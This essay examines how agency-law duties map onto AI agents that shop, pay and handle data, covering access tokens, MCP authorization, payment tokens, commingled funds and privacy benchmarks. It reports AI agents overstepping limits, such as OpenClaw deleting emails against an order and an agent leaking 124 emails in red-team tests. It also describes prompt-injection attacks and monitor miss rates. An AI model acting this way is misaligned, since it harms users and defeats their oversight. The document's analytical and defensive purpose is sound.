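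Developers have since said more about such conflicts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "No other objectives" commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment covers OpenAI's own intentions, but a shop that builds on its models writes its own instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Claude should generally follow a business's unexplained instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, though users have some entitlements that a business cannot override. A shop has a legitimate business reason to favour its own brands, so this test is looser than a duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads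 the document as generally putting Anthropic's interests above those of users. The constitution's own ranking is of how much Claude should trust each party, and it is not strict, but it also places users last.

Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to tell outsiders that they are AI agents and whom they represent. If a human agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the other party can hold the agent to the contract. That remedy fails against an AI agent because software has no money. Their example is bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. When nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and may not know whom to pursue.

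### What companies would have to build

*AI Agents and the Law* and its sequel concentrate on the model's behaviour. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, objects that correcting the behaviour can leave its cause in place. A developer that profits from keeping users engaged still has that conflict of interest after training the model to flatter them less, and makes every later decision under it. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from, which breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds.

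Lange therefore places the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer, or on whichever company controls the relevant feature. They apply where people rely on an AI assistant over a long period, and the measures concern the organisation more than the software:

- For loyalty, the company would separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the features that affect users. Independent reviewers would check its training methods.
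- For care, it would monitor its users as a group for harms that build up too slowly for one person to notice.
- For candour, it would announce important changes in advance and explain them.
- For good faith, it would record its reasons for each major revision, so that others could check whether users had authorised that kind of change.

A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict by stopping it from influencing decisions, and if that also fails, it must give up the conflicted activity. Lange doubts that neutralising will work where the company trains the model to increase engagement. Neutralising looks more feasible for commissions, where a provider could keep the list of paying shops away from the system that ranks products. The provider could also eliminate the conflict by refusing commissions altogether.

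In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) concentrates on what users see. An AI agent that advises on small-business loans would disclose, at the top of its message, that payday lenders had funded the platform. It would ask about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation and would not prolong the conversation to raise engagement. The funding notice, like other disclosures, does little for a user who has let the AI agent shop unattended.

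Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the AI agent and the organisation that runs it as one system. It calls for guarantees at five levels: the organisation's governance, its use of data, the AI agent's instructions and tools, its communication with other AI agents, and identity and payments. The paper describes what each level should achieve but not how to build it. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, Consumer Reports and Stanford are now developing prototypes together.

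### Rules are easier to encode than standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule states in advance what someone must or must not do, such as "do not put the user's money in the provider's account". A standard states an aim, such as "act loyally", and leaves a judge to decide whether particular conduct met it.

An engineer can enforce the rule about money with ordinary code that looks up who owns the receiving account before each transfer and blocks the payment if the owner is the provider. The check doesn't depend on what the user wants, and a prompt injection cannot override it. A tester can confirm that it works by attempting a forbidden transfer. Checking whether an AI agent chose a hotel loyally would require knowing what the user cared about, which other hotels were available, and why the agent preferred this one.

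Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate a model's judgment, because rigid rules give bad results in situations their writers did not foresee. They make an exception where errors would do serious harm, where judgment may be unreliable, or where a flexible approach would invite manipulation. An AI agent that holds a bank password meets all three conditions.

Rules still have drawbacks. A ban on every payment to the provider would stop an AI agent from renewing the user's subscription. A company can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. It might keep users' money in a separate account, as required, but choose a bank with poor interest rates because the bank paid the company a fee.

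Most duties combine rules and standards. A $100 spending limit is a rule, but the agent's implied authority below that limit is a standard. Desai and Riedl suggest that the duty to avoid conflicts of interest in commerce may be clear enough for companies to build agents that meet it and prove that they did. That is plausible for commissions, which a company can refuse, but much less so for favouring the company's own products, because the best product depends on how a shopper weighs price against quality and delivery time.

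### Writing a standard before the facts are known

A court applies a standard to one dispute, after hearing evidence from both sides. In the nursing-home cases, the judges could ask what each patient had said to the relative who signed. A designer has to decide how an AI agent should treat such a signature before any patient has said anything, and the decision will apply to every user. If the decision is wrong, the AI agent may repeat the error thousands of times before anyone notices, although the provider can then correct it everywhere at once.

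Training a model on broad principles means developers don't have to foresee every case, but someone still has to say what the principles mean. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers' guidance on a principle like fairness often consists of a few short scenarios. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes borrowing the method of precedent, in which each decided case makes a general principle more specific and guides later decisions. A provider could build a collection of such cases, starting with the parcel, the eggs and the phonograph. The model would also have to apply them consistently, which *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as an open research problem.

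Such a collection would probably help with everyday purchases. But in court, the principal can argue against the legal agent before a neutral judge. Here the provider would decide the cases itself, including those in which it had something to gain. The independent reviewers Lange proposes would reduce this problem if they could also see the system prompts.

Desai and Riedl suggest that legislators might protect companies that pass rigorous tests from liability. Companies may have a reason to adopt good practices even without such a law. They point to eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including action against counterfeits, although nothing required it to. They say this helped eBay win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. Legal protection for passing a test would be riskier, because a company could prepare its AI agent for the test and still steer users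 in ways the test did not cover. It would help if courts could still examine the agent's actual purchases.

### Users who want to harm someone else

Cheong and colleagues worry about an "AI henchman" that would help its user cheat others. Riedl and Desai would address this worry by having developers train for loyalty "except when the actions violate the law". This exception matches the limit on a legal agent's duty of obedience and covers the clearest cases, such as fraud and theft.

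The exception is hard to apply. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the law can be silent or ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer must first decide which country's law applies, since the user, the servers and the person harmed may be in different countries. Many offences also depend on intent, a concept that may not suit software. Kolt and colleagues suggest having an AI system follow the rules that would apply to a human who did the same thing. An AI agent selling a used car would then refuse to lie about its mileage, and no one would have to settle whether software can intend to deceive.

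Much harmful conduct is lawful. An AI agent could reserve tables at five restaurants for its user and cancel four of them an hour before dinner. Few people would go to this trouble, and a human assistant who did would soon become unwelcome. If millions of AI agents did it, restaurants would suffer badly even though no user had broken the law. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "lower bound" for this kind of reason.

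Erickson would go further and have AI agents refuse "highly unethical" acts as well, weighing how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on the user or others. But the provider decides what counts as unethical. The AI agent that paid $50 extra to support a shop's stance on animal cruelty was also acting on an ethical view, and Riedl and Desai call that disloyal. Harm to the user raises a similar dispute. Erickson wants an AI agent to gently challenge a user's unhealthy impulses, while Lange argues that a developer breaches good faith if it makes an existing assistant more resistant to its users merely because it thinks this is good for them.

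A narrower addition would cover much of the gap. Askell and colleagues want Claude, when it negotiates for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An AI agent built this way could bargain hard over a sofa but could not invent a rival offer. If it declined a lawful request out of concern for other people, it could tell the user, who could then do the task personally or choose another provider. The addition would not prevent the mass cancellation of restaurant tables, because each AI agent could be honest and considerate in its own booking and still add to the total. Restaurants could address that by requiring deposits, or legislators by passing a statute, more easily than engineers could by defining loyalty better.

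## Whether permissions can keep an AI agent within its authority

The duty to stay within actual authority seems the easiest of a legal agent's duties to implement in software. An employer who wants an assistant to spend no more than $500 on stationery can trust the assistant to respect the limit, or can enforce it by handing over a prepaid card with $500 on it, since any larger payment will fail. Engineers call enforced limits like this access controls, and they used them for people and programs long before AI agents existed.

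The law on authority has fairly close counterparts in access control. A token's scope, the list of actions it permits, corresponds to the principal's instructions about what a legal agent may do. A token can expire, or the user can withdraw it, much as a principal can dismiss a legal agent. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent needs authority to appoint a subagent, which resembles a limit on passing access to other AI agents. A service can enforce these limits without relying on the AI agent's judgment.

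### What goes wrong with a shared password

The quickest way to let an AI agent into an account is to give it the user's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that undermines accountability. The service records the agent's login as the user's, so if $900 leaves the account, the records may not show whether the user or the agent sent it. The same problem arises when an agent runs on the user's computer under the user's account, because its commands look like the user's.

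A password gives an AI agent all the access the user has. An agent that needs to read one bank statement could use the same password to change the postal address or send a transfer. To revoke that access, the user has to change the password, which also disconnects anything else that relies on it.

API keys have similar faults. They often give broad access to a service, they last a long time, and they do not prove who is using them. As NIST points out, people also leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief or another program can find them.

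### How delegated access works

The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software limited access to an account without revealing the password. Anyone who has let a scheduling app read their calendar has probably used it. For an AI agent, the process runs as follows:

1. The AI agent's software sends the user to a login page run by or for the service that holds the account, with a list of the scopes it wants, such as "read calendar" or "send mail".
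2. The user logs in on that page and accepts or refuses the request.
3. If the user accepts, an authorization server, the system that manages permissions for the service, issues an access token to the software.
4. The software presents the token with every request. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action.
5. When the token expires, the software must get another. The user can also withdraw the permission without changing the password.

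The service can now distinguish the AI agent from its user, and a thief who steals the access token can use only the access it grants, and only until it expires. But the agent's access can outlast the token, because many services also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A permission can therefore last a year even if each access token lasts only an hour.

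OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. If a mail service offers only one scope, covering reading, sending and deleting, the user must grant all three permissions or none. NIST describes an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software ask for something much more specific, such as one payment to a named company. NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

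*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each AI agent its own short-lived identity, tied to a signature of its current code and model. A service would check that identity before every critical operation. If a provider replaced the model halfway through a job, a bank using this check could at least notice the change. This matters because a user who authorized an agent running one model has not necessarily agreed to another.

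### Withdrawing access and passing it on

Under the rule of apparent authority, if a company dismisses its buyer, a shop that has not heard of the dismissal can often hold the company to the buyer's next order. An AI agent's access token can similarly keep working after the user withdraws it, because some services check only the token's digital signature and don't ask the authorization server whether it is still valid. Those services accept the token until it expires, so a token that lasts ten minutes protects the user better than one that lasts a month. Withdrawing a token also cannot recover a file that the agent has already copied.

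AI agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other AI agents. An agent planning a trip might ask a second to book the hotel, and the second might ask a third to compare reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, describes a system in which every hand-over carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when, and for what. A hand-over can narrow permissions but not widen them. If the trip planner may spend $1,000, it can let the hotel agent spend $600 but not $1,200, and the agent that compares reviews may need no access to money.

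The Alliance considers it an advantage that any service can verify the whole chain offline. This makes the check faster, but an offline check can't detect whether the user has just withdrawn the permission. The practical solution is again to make permissions expire quickly.

Chains of this kind are not yet routine. According to the software company WorkOS, NIST treats access that passes through several AI agents as an open question. Narrowing permissions also does not settle who is responsible for a mistake further down the chain. A signed record can identify the AI agent that booked the wrong hotel, but a contract or statute must still determine which company is responsible. The draft AI AGENT Act also sets conditions for passing on authority that go beyond narrowing permissions.

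### An optional rule in a widely used standard

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. An agent reaches each tool through a program called an MCP server. The protocol's OAuth rules require the agent's software to name the server for which it wants a token, and require the server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. This stops a weather tool, for example, from accepting a token for the user's mailbox and passing it on.

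The software should also begin with the fewest scopes it needs. If it later attempts something its token does not cover, the server can refuse and name the missing scope. The software can then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate over a long job unless somebody withdraws them, so an AI agent that needed to send one email on Monday may still be able to send email on Friday.

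All of this applies only if the people who build a server choose to use it. At the end of October 2026, the protocol's working draft still described authorization as "OPTIONAL". The revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes as current in September, made OAuth safer but did not require it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that software must now check which authorization server has answered it, if the answer includes that information, and may not reuse one server's client credentials with another.

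Some servers, such as one that publishes train timetables, don't need a login, but many others leave it out too. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 of them, about 41%, let anyone use their tools without a credential. In a random sample of these, the researchers found some that could expose sensitive data. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller but closer audit from July, which found weaknesses in authentication at 380 of 414 servers. This is a broader category because it includes servers that require a credential but check it badly. Neither figure measures how many people lost anything, but both suggest that a user who carefully limits an AI agent's access to one service may be connecting it to another with no limits.

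### NIST's work on the identity of AI agents

In the United States, NIST would be the natural source of a common standard, and the AI AGENT Act would give it that job. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has begun work but has mostly gathered opinions so far. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center asks basic questions, such as whether an AI agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

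The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on 10 November. NCCoE still planned a project to demonstrate how companies could identify AI agents and control their access. In mid-November, its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", used here to mean AI) had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources. NCCoE was still inviting comments to help it decide the project's scope and had not yet drafted a description.

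NIST has moved faster on tokens in general, and in September it finished its guidelines on protecting them from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes these as recommendations to federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A second post on AI agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

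Most of this work is for organisations. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, describes the proposed demonstration as one for enterprise settings, where an employer can register every AI agent and decide what it may open. A bank has no such control over the software its customers use at home. NIST accepts that consumers are the harder case, and that they will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is at an early stage of looking for a way to give an AI agent its own login tied to its user.

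### ChatGPT Wallet and Visa's tokens

Card payments are further along, partly because card networks already knew how to replace a card number with a temporary one. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets AI agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI first offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who use it through the company's "dots" AI agents.

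The user enters their card details once. When the AI agent is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The agent pays with the substitute, and the charge appears on the real card.

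This keeps the real number out of the text the model reads, where a prompt injection might get the model to reveal it. OpenAI separately tells users, in *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data*, not to type card numbers or PINs into ChatGPT. Each approval also records what the user allowed. Other companies have developed signed mandates for this purpose.

Even with its user's full authority, an AI agent can use ChatGPT Wallet only where shops accept it. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) reports that fraud filters may reject legitimate purchases, that Amazon prevents AI agents from buying on its platform, and that United Airlines planned to stop them from booking tickets.

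Visa had announced a broader system in June, with tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases" (Visa, 2026), so that one AI agent should not be able to use a token issued to another. Users can set spending limits, restrict the kinds of merchant and require approval for some purchases, and the network checks these limits as each payment comes in. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and lets it buy a pair (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, 2026).

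A cap works while the user is asleep, and it works as well on the thousandth purchase as on the first. But it only roughly describes what the user wants. With a limit of $150 and a restriction to electronics shops, the AI agent could still buy headphones that don't fit the user's phone, or a $140 keyboard. A user who looked at an approval screen would notice the keyboard. OpenAI expects to move towards Visa's model eventually, in which users set limits on spending, categories or periods and leave individual purchases to the AI agent.

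### Paying a $180 bill in two ways

Suppose a user owes an electricity company $180 and asks an AI agent to pay from a bank account. The user could give the agent the bank password. If the bank allows it, they could instead give the agent a token that permits payments only to that company's account, up to $200 in total, for 24 hours.

| What happens | With the bank password | With the limited token |
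|---|---|---|
| Planted text tells the AI agent to send $900 to a stranger | The bank receives what looks like the user's own order | The bank refuses because the payee is wrong |
| The AI agent misreads the bill and tries to pay $1,800 | The payment can go through if the money is there | The bank refuses because the amount is over $200 |
| The AI agent pays the bill twice | Both payments can go through | The bank refuses the second, which would bring the total to $360 |
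| The AI agent copies old bank statements | The password opens them | The token does not |
| A thief steals the credential a month later | It works until the user changes the password | It expired weeks ago |
| The AI agent pays $195 instead of $180 | The payment can go through | The payment can go through |
| The user's flatmate has already paid the bill | The payment can go through | The payment can go through |

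The token prevents the worst losses, including the $900 theft, and guards against ordinary mistakes about the amount. With a password instead, the user would depend on the bank's fraud checks to catch such losses and mistakes.

Small details in the token matter a great deal. If the $200 limit applied to each payment instead of the total, the AI agent could pay $180 repeatedly for a day. The payee must also be correct from the start. If the user took the account number from a forged bill, the token would permit a payment of up to $200 to the forger.

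A tight limit can also block something the user would have wanted. Suppose a $25 late fee brings the bill to $205, which is $5 over the limit, and the company will cut off the electricity tomorrow unless it is paid. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably pay the extra $5 or phone to ask. Agency law might well treat the payment as incidental to the job, but the bank would refuse it, and the AI agent would have to reach the user in time to get a new token.

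### Harm within the permissions

Permissions fail to keep an agent within its authority when they allow more than the user's instructions do. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's emails despite an order to wait for approval. The order legally limited the agent's actual authority, but it was only text for the model to follow, and the agent's access to the mailbox still allowed deletion. An access token that allowed reading and labelling but not deletion would have prevented the loss. The researcher wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using, so her right to withdraw its authority was of little use when she needed it.

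*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes tests in which researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave in a live environment with email accounts and files. One agent gave the records of 124 emails, some of them sensitive, to a person who was not its owner. A narrower token would have helped less here, because the agent needed to read the mailbox and send messages to do its job. Both actions were permitted, and the breach came from combining them for the wrong person. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with proper access uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

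### What stricter controls cost

A control can address that problem by tracking the data as well as checking each action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tested a system called CaMeL that does this. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks fixed rules before every action.

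The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace accounts. With CaMeL, the AI agent completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that planted text could not make it break the rules. Without any defence, it completed 84%. Seven percentage points is a small loss for someone whose AI agent handles a bank account, though perhaps too much for someone who only wants a restaurant booked. But the guarantee would have protected the 124 emails only if someone had already written a rule about who could receive them, and it does not help a user whose request the first model misunderstands.

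Another approach is to have a second model judge whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes such a check for its programming AI agent. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is much better than no check, and it can catch things that no fixed rule describes. But it is far less reliable than a bank refusing any payment over $200, and would be a poor substitute for that limit.

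### The purpose behind an instruction

Many of the gaps in these controls arise because they don't account for the user's purpose. An agent's actual authority can change while its token stays the same. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to sell $20,000 of shares on Friday to pay the deposit on a flat. On Thursday, the flat's seller emails to pull out. A human legal agent who had read the email would be unlikely to go ahead without asking. The token still permits the sale because it records the amount and date but not the reason for the sale.

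A user could write the reason into the permission, for instance by allowing the agent to sell shares only if the purchase of the flat is going ahead. A person or model must then interpret the correspondence to decide whether it is, and a forged email could mislead them. Purposes are also hard to list in advance. The user may want the shares sold for the deposit, but not if the price has halved overnight, and may never have thought to mention that exception.

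Permissions are therefore better at setting the outer limits of an AI agent's authority than at specifying which actions within those limits the user has authorized. A $20 spending limit would have stopped the agent from buying the $12,000 espresso machine, but not from buying the unrequested $5 coffee.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent can ask the user whenever the purpose is in doubt, but NIST warns that this stops working if it happens too often. Criminals already exploit this weakness by sending someone repeated login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks permission for every small step can teach its user the same habit of approving requests to make them stop. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves almost every request is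 unlikely to read the next one closely.

Users may also choose to turn off approval requests. Forestell expects most purchases to need approval at first, but he imagines an AI agent asking a customer who has approved a thousand of them, "Do you want me to just not check?" A company that wants more sales has a reason to have the agent ask this early.

An AI agent can also request things it should not have. MCP lets a server request more information from the user during a task, and NIST points out that it could request a password. A user who supplies it gives the AI agent the broad access that the tokens were meant to avoid. The protocol includes a warning to developers against using this feature for sensitive information.

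An AI agent can ask for permission less often if the user approves a plan for the whole job, which NIST compares to a flight plan. For a holiday, the user might approve the dates, the airline and a maximum price, and the agent would ask again only if it had to depart from them. Desai and Riedl similarly propose that an AI agent explain its plan before doing anything irreversible. A user can read one plan more carefully than dozens of separate requests, but the plan is only useful if it mentions the things the user cares about.

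An approval is also uncertain evidence of what the user wants. A human assistant who knows that the boss signs everything unread cannot reasonably treat a signature on page 30 as a wish to buy a car. Similarly, if a provider can see from its records that a user approves every request within a second, it would have trouble arguing that the user's next approval showed a wish to make a $4,000 purchase unlike any before it. The provider could delay that request or ask the user to type the amount.

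## Keeping the user's money and data apart, and taking nothing from them

A narrow permission limits how much of a user's money an AI agent can spend, but it doesn't keep that money apart from other people's. Agency law makes keeping it apart a separate duty. A legal agent who pays a client's $1,000 into a personal bank account has commingled the money and breached that duty, even if the full $1,000 is still there a year later.

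### Why mixing is wrong when nothing is missing

If a principal's $1,000 sits alone in an account under the principal's name, the account proves whose money it is. Once the legal agent mixes it with other money, the main proof left is the books, which the legal agent usually keeps. The first Restatement of Agency, in a passage the Nebraska Supreme Court (1937) quoted, therefore forbade legal agents to mix a principal's things with their own so as to "destroy their identity". A legal agent who admits receiving the principal's money must also show what became of it.

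Mixing the money also exposes the principal to the legal agent's creditors. If the legal agent goes bankrupt, the principal can recover money in a separate account directly, but a principal who cannot distinguish their money from the rest may have to claim alongside the other creditors.

Both problems arose in *Yates et al. v. Arden et al*, which the Circuit Court of the District of Columbia decided in 1838. D. D. Arden had sold lottery tickets on commission for Yates and McIntire. He died owing them about $31,000 and left land he had bought largely with their money. Two other creditors also wanted payment from the land and denied that Yates and McIntire should be paid first. Arden's heirs said he had run a profitable business of his own, which would mean some of the land was really his, but they could not show which part.

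Chief Judge Cranch applied a rule from a treatise. A legal agent who mixes the principal's property with his own, when he should have kept it separate, has to distinguish the two. If he cannot, all of it counts as the principal's. Yates and McIntire could therefore treat all the land as theirs, and the court ordered its sale. The rule was hard on the heirs, who complained that the estate's administrator was also Yates and McIntire's agent and held all of Arden's books. But the opposite rule would reward a legal agent for keeping bad records. PocketLaw's *Mingling Goods of Principal and Agent* reproduces a similar rule that has been in Georgia's code since 1863, but that rule applies only to someone who mixes the goods wilfully.

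### Three users and a missing $300

Suppose three users give a provider money for its AI agent to spend on their shopping. Ruth pays in $500, then Omar $300, then Lena $200. The provider keeps the money in one account, which should hold $1,000 but holds only $700.

If each user had a separate account, the balances would show whose money had gone. The pooled account shows only that $300 is missing. Perhaps the AI agent bought something for Omar and the provider failed to record it, or perhaps the provider paid one of its own bills. What each user gets back depends on how a court divides the remainder:

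| User | Paid in | Everyone shares the loss in proportion | The earliest deposit bears the loss | Evidence shows the money went on Omar's shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $500 | $350 | $200 | $500 |
| Omar | $300 | $210 | $300 | $0 |
| Lena | $200 | $140 | $200 | $200 |

Ruth could lose $300, $150 or nothing, although she did the same thing in each case. The rule in *Yates* applies between an innocent owner and the person who mixed the money. It does not help Ruth, because all three users are innocent.

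The users would be better off if the provider had also kept $600 of its own money in the account. The account should then hold $1,600 but holds $1,300. The provider cannot show which dollars are its own, so the users could recover their full $1,000 and the provider would bear the loss. Read literally, the rule would give the users the entire $1,300. Cranch also allowed for a milder result, in which the court sells the property and pays the debt from the proceeds.

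### Three ways to handle the money

The simplest way to avoid commingling is for the provider never to hold the money. With a payment token, the shop charges the user's card, so the provider has no balance to mix or lose. A refund to the original card goes back to the user, but if the provider instead collected refunds as credit towards later purchases, it would be holding the user's money.

Robinhood (2026) gives an AI agent that trades shares a separate account, and the agent can use only the money its user has moved there. An agent that shops gets its own virtual card, with a spending limit that only the user can set. By default, the agent cannot see the user's main card number or other account information, and the user can delete the card at any time.

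A customer who puts $500 in the trading account can lose no more than that on shares bought with cash. The cap may be less reliable for other investments. Robinhood launched the service with shares only and planned to add options, and its *Put institutional power to work* warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

This separation has a different purpose from the one in agency law, since both accounts belong to the customer. It protects the rest of the customer's money from the AI agent's mistakes and makes those mistakes easier to trace, because the AI agent's trades are kept separate from the customer's other investments.

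A provider that pools its users' balances creates the most risk. The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies, which was not an AI company, shows how this can go wrong. Synapse connected savings and other financial apps to the banks that held their customers' money. From 2023 it moved many customers' deposits into omnibus accounts, which hold many people's money under one name, and it was responsible for tracking who owned what. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes what followed.

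By September 2023, one of the banks, Evolve, was holding tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Synapse and Evolve blamed each other. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in May it cut off Evolve's access to its online records. Evolve froze the accounts, so customers could not use their debit cards or receive their wages. Another bank hired a former Synapse employee to help it reconcile the records. Some customers waited more than eight months for money, and many had still not received their full balance in August 2025. The bankruptcy trustee estimated the total shortfall at $60 million to $90 million.

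The CFPB alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and had failed to make sure those records matched the banks'. It did not accuse the company of stealing the money. The agency later said it would pay victims $46 million from a fund of penalties it had collected, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. That is $14 million less than the lowest estimate of the shortfall.

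### What money-transmission law requires

In most US states, a company that takes in customers' money and pays it out for them needs a licence as a money transmitter. How these laws apply to payments by AI agents remains unsettled, according to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* by the law firm Fenwick. The states' rules also differ, although their bank regulators approved a model law in 2021. The CSBS's *Money Transmission Modernization Act Adoption Status* (2024) counted 19 states that had introduced related bills that year.

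Minnesota Statutes' *Maintenance of Permissible Investments* requires a licensed company to hold at all times approved investments worth at least what it owes its customers. If the company becomes insolvent, it holds those investments in trust for the customers, "even if commingled with other assets", and its other creditors cannot seize them. The customers share the investments in proportion to what the company owes each of them.

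The law therefore requires a provider to back its users' money, but not to keep it separate. In the example, the provider would break the law as soon as its approved investments fell below $1,000, whoever took the missing $300. If it then became insolvent with $700 of those investments left, Ruth would get $350, Omar $210 and Lena $140. This is better for them than sharing the money with the provider's other creditors, such as its landlord. But the division works only if someone knows how much each customer should have, and the banks could not quickly work that out after Synapse failed. A provider that pools money should also have to check its records against the bank's every day.

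### Memory, files and shared AI agents

An AI agent can also mix data that should stay separate. It may carry a fact from one task into another, read work and personal files together, or serve several people who should not see each other's information. Researchers often judge these cases by "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to a landlord.

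CIMemories (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main tests of memory. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the test gives a model a detailed profile of an invented person and sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which details are appropriate for each task. Medical history, for example, should stay out of the loan application. Leading models had violation rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

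Leaks accumulate as an AI agent does more work for the same person. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model on the CIMemories benchmark and found that, after 48 tasks, it had wrongly disclosed about 26% of personal details at least once. Special training kept that share below 5%, so better models may reduce the problem considerably.

Another test, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 models. Each received about ten memories and a question to which some of them were irrelevant. In the median model, irrelevant memories clearly distorted the answer in 53% of 200 cases. The researchers had searched for combinations likely to cause failures, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The answers also went to the user, not to an outsider.

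Harmless facts can reveal a secret when an AI agent combines them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory later shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. If the user then asks for a packing list, the AI agent might mention the counselling, although the user never did.

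Yang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind and used them to test six memory systems with a small language model. They told the model not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, it still revealed the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. The figure was 22.9% when the model could read every past conversation in full. A filter that checks each fact as it enters memory cannot reliably prevent this, because the date and the code look harmless on their own.

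AI agents also leak information from work files. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tested AI agents on office tasks, violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9% across models, and agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Most of those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra disclosed too much when a personnel officer asked it to write an update about a job candidate using information from Gmail and Google Docs. AI agents in that study protected credit card numbers far better than information such as personal preferences.

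The closest parallel to the pooled bank account is an AI agent that serves several people. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 scenarios in which a team shares one system. They labelled each fact by whether the task needed it and who was allowed to see it. For example, someone scheduling a meeting may need to know that a colleague is unavailable at ten, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment.

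When one AI agent could read everything, the eight models used an average of 36.8% of the facts they should have left out. When each person had a separate agent that saw only that person's information and had to ask the other agents for anything else, the average fell to 19.0%, but the agents also missed more of what they needed. Claude Fable 5.1 found 98.7% of the necessary facts when it could read everything and 67.5% when it had to ask.

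Shared memory undid much of the benefit of using separate AI agents. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with separate agents, between 14.9% and 28.0% of restricted facts reached someone who should not have had them, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Adding a memory store that every agent could read, alongside private ones, raised the range to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

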